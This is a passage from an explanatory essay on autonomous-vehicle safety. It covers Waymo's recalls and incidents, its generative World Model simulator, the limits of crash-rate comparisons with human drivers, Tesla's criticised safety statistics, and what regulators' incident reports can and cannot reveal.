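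The school-bus violations do not seem to have been learned from human drivers, although human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board reviewed how often they do so before it decided on the recall. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August 2025 release. If the cars had learned it from years of recordings, it should probably have appeared earlier.

On Interstate 280, the Waymo car tried to get past police who were running a *traffic break*, in which patrol cars zigzag across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Copying people would have helped. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police the first time.

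None of this rules out copied habits. A company could test for a copied habit by removing the recordings that contain it, retraining the policy and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. Outsiders can't do this because they have neither the recordings nor the software.

### Simulating what the fleet has never met

A simulator may be able to supply situations that neither human drivers nor a company's own cars have ever encountered. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a network that generates driving scenes. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that produces interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. After further training, the network can generate both camera images and the lidar readings that Waymo's cars would receive.

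A simulator trained only on a company's own road data is limited to what the company's cars have recorded. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by then, but had presumably encountered few tornadoes. Waymo's World Model can generate a tornado, an elephant in the road or a lorry facing the wrong way.

Engineers can control the simulated scenes by changing the car's own movements, rearranging the road and the other traffic, or describing a scene in words. Changing the car's movements lets them replay a real encounter to see what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Waymo gives the example of checking whether a car that yielded could safely have driven "more confidently", so it evidently treats assertiveness as something to test and adjust. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a scene with simulated lidar.

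In terms of the two-worlds argument, the videos are another source of information that might rule out one of the worlds. How much they help depends on what they show, which Waymo doesn't describe. People tend to film things that strike them, and most of the situations that led to Waymo's recalls are too ordinary for people to film. A collection of videos may well have more tornadoes than badly placed cones on an exit ramp at night or officers who disappear behind a van for two seconds.

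Videos are also better at showing how something looks than how it behaves. Brown water looks much the same whether it is 10 centimetres deep or 60, so a generated flood can look convincing and still have the wrong effect on the car. The dynamics model in ReQueST had a similar weakness, putting imaginary red blocks in arbitrary places. Even with a perfect scene, the right action has to come from a reward, a rule or a person.

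Waymo's demonstration scenes included a simulated cul-de-sac full of floodwater and floating furniture. About two months later, a real Waymo car drove on through a flooded 40 mph road. A company's ability to simulate floods is only weak evidence that its cars can deal with them. The incident doesn't prove that the simulator failed, because a cul-de-sac is unlike a 40 mph road and Waymo hasn't said whether its cars practised in that scene.

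Engineers also have to choose which scenes to simulate, and they can only ask for things they have already thought of, such as an elephant. An automatic search for scenes where the policy fails, like the adversary that beat KataGo, could find cases that nobody thought of, provided the simulator represents them correctly.

### Low crash rates and rare failures

Waymo's strongest evidence of safety is its crash rate. According to Michigan Public, the company reported in late 2025 that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates. Potter gives newer figures of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. Michigan Public adds that analyses by *Ars Technica* and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer.

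In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues divided the number of Waymo crashes by the miles its cars had driven without a human driver. They estimated a comparable rate for human drivers from police records and traffic volumes in the same areas, giving more weight to the places where Waymo drives most and adjusting for minor crashes that people don't report to the police. The study covered only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways.

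One objection is that Waymo itself produces the main comparison with human drivers and chooses the benchmark. Another is that the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Beating that average benefits the public, but it doesn't show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober driver in a new car.

There is also too little data on deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 2.4 per 200 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would still have a 31% chance of having at most one death over that distance. Injuries are much more common, so the evidence on them is better.

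Tesla's comparisons have more serious problems. Its executives have called FSD ten times safer than human driving, and Elon Musk has shown a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. According to the senators' letter, which draws largely on a Reuters investigation, Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with a federal count of crashes that required a tow, many of which are milder. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the much older average American fleet. It counts a crash against FSD only if the system was active within five seconds beforehand, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over six seconds before a crash, Tesla doesn't count it against FSD.

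A driverless car can have an excellent average safety record and still perform terribly in rare situations. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles on every kind of road, while a robotaxi has 0.8 per million in normal conditions and 1,000 per million in unusual ones, which make up one mile in 10,000. Normal conditions add about 0.8 to the robotaxi's overall rate and unusual ones add 0.1, for a total of about 0.9 crashes per million miles. That is about 78% lower than the human rate, even though the robotaxi is 250 times as dangerous as a human driver in unusual conditions.

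Waymo's real failures affect the average even less than the failures in this example. According to the company, neither the closed-lane entries nor the school-bus violations in its 2025 recall caused a collision, so they don't appear in a crash rate. If a car passing a school bus misses a crossing child only by luck, the crash rate is the same as if the car had driven safely. Some collisions do raise questions about particular situations. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating one from January 2026, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

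### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports have the opposite weakness, because they record failures and leave out successes. If Waymo's cars illegally passed 20 stopped school buses in a year, their failure rate would be 10% if they had met 200 stopped buses, but 0.01% if they had met 200,000. As the senators point out, NHTSA's crash-reporting rule does not require companies to submit mileage or fleet size. It also leaves out near misses and traffic violations that don't involve a crash. Waymo's recalls covered 46% more vehicles in November 2026 than in December 2025, so a rise in incidents over that time could come from growth alone. Passing a stopped bus is unacceptable however large the fleet is, but growth makes it hard to judge whether a fix had any effect.

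The reports also give no way to trace a failure to the training data. Filings describe what a car did and sometimes which part of the software was responsible, in the company's own words. They don't list the situations that human drivers recorded or engineers simulated. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that meet situations they have "no script to handle". That may well be true of the traffic break, but it is an inference, because a sensor or recognition error, a badly ranked rule, an outdated map or a remote operator's mistake could each produce the same behaviour.

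Investigators can narrow down the cause of a crash if companies give them enough detail. For every crash in its FSD investigation, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including what the system perceived, whether that was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. Such a timeline could distinguish a car that missed a red light from one that detected the light and drove on. To find out why the second car drove on, investigators would also need to know what it had learned from.
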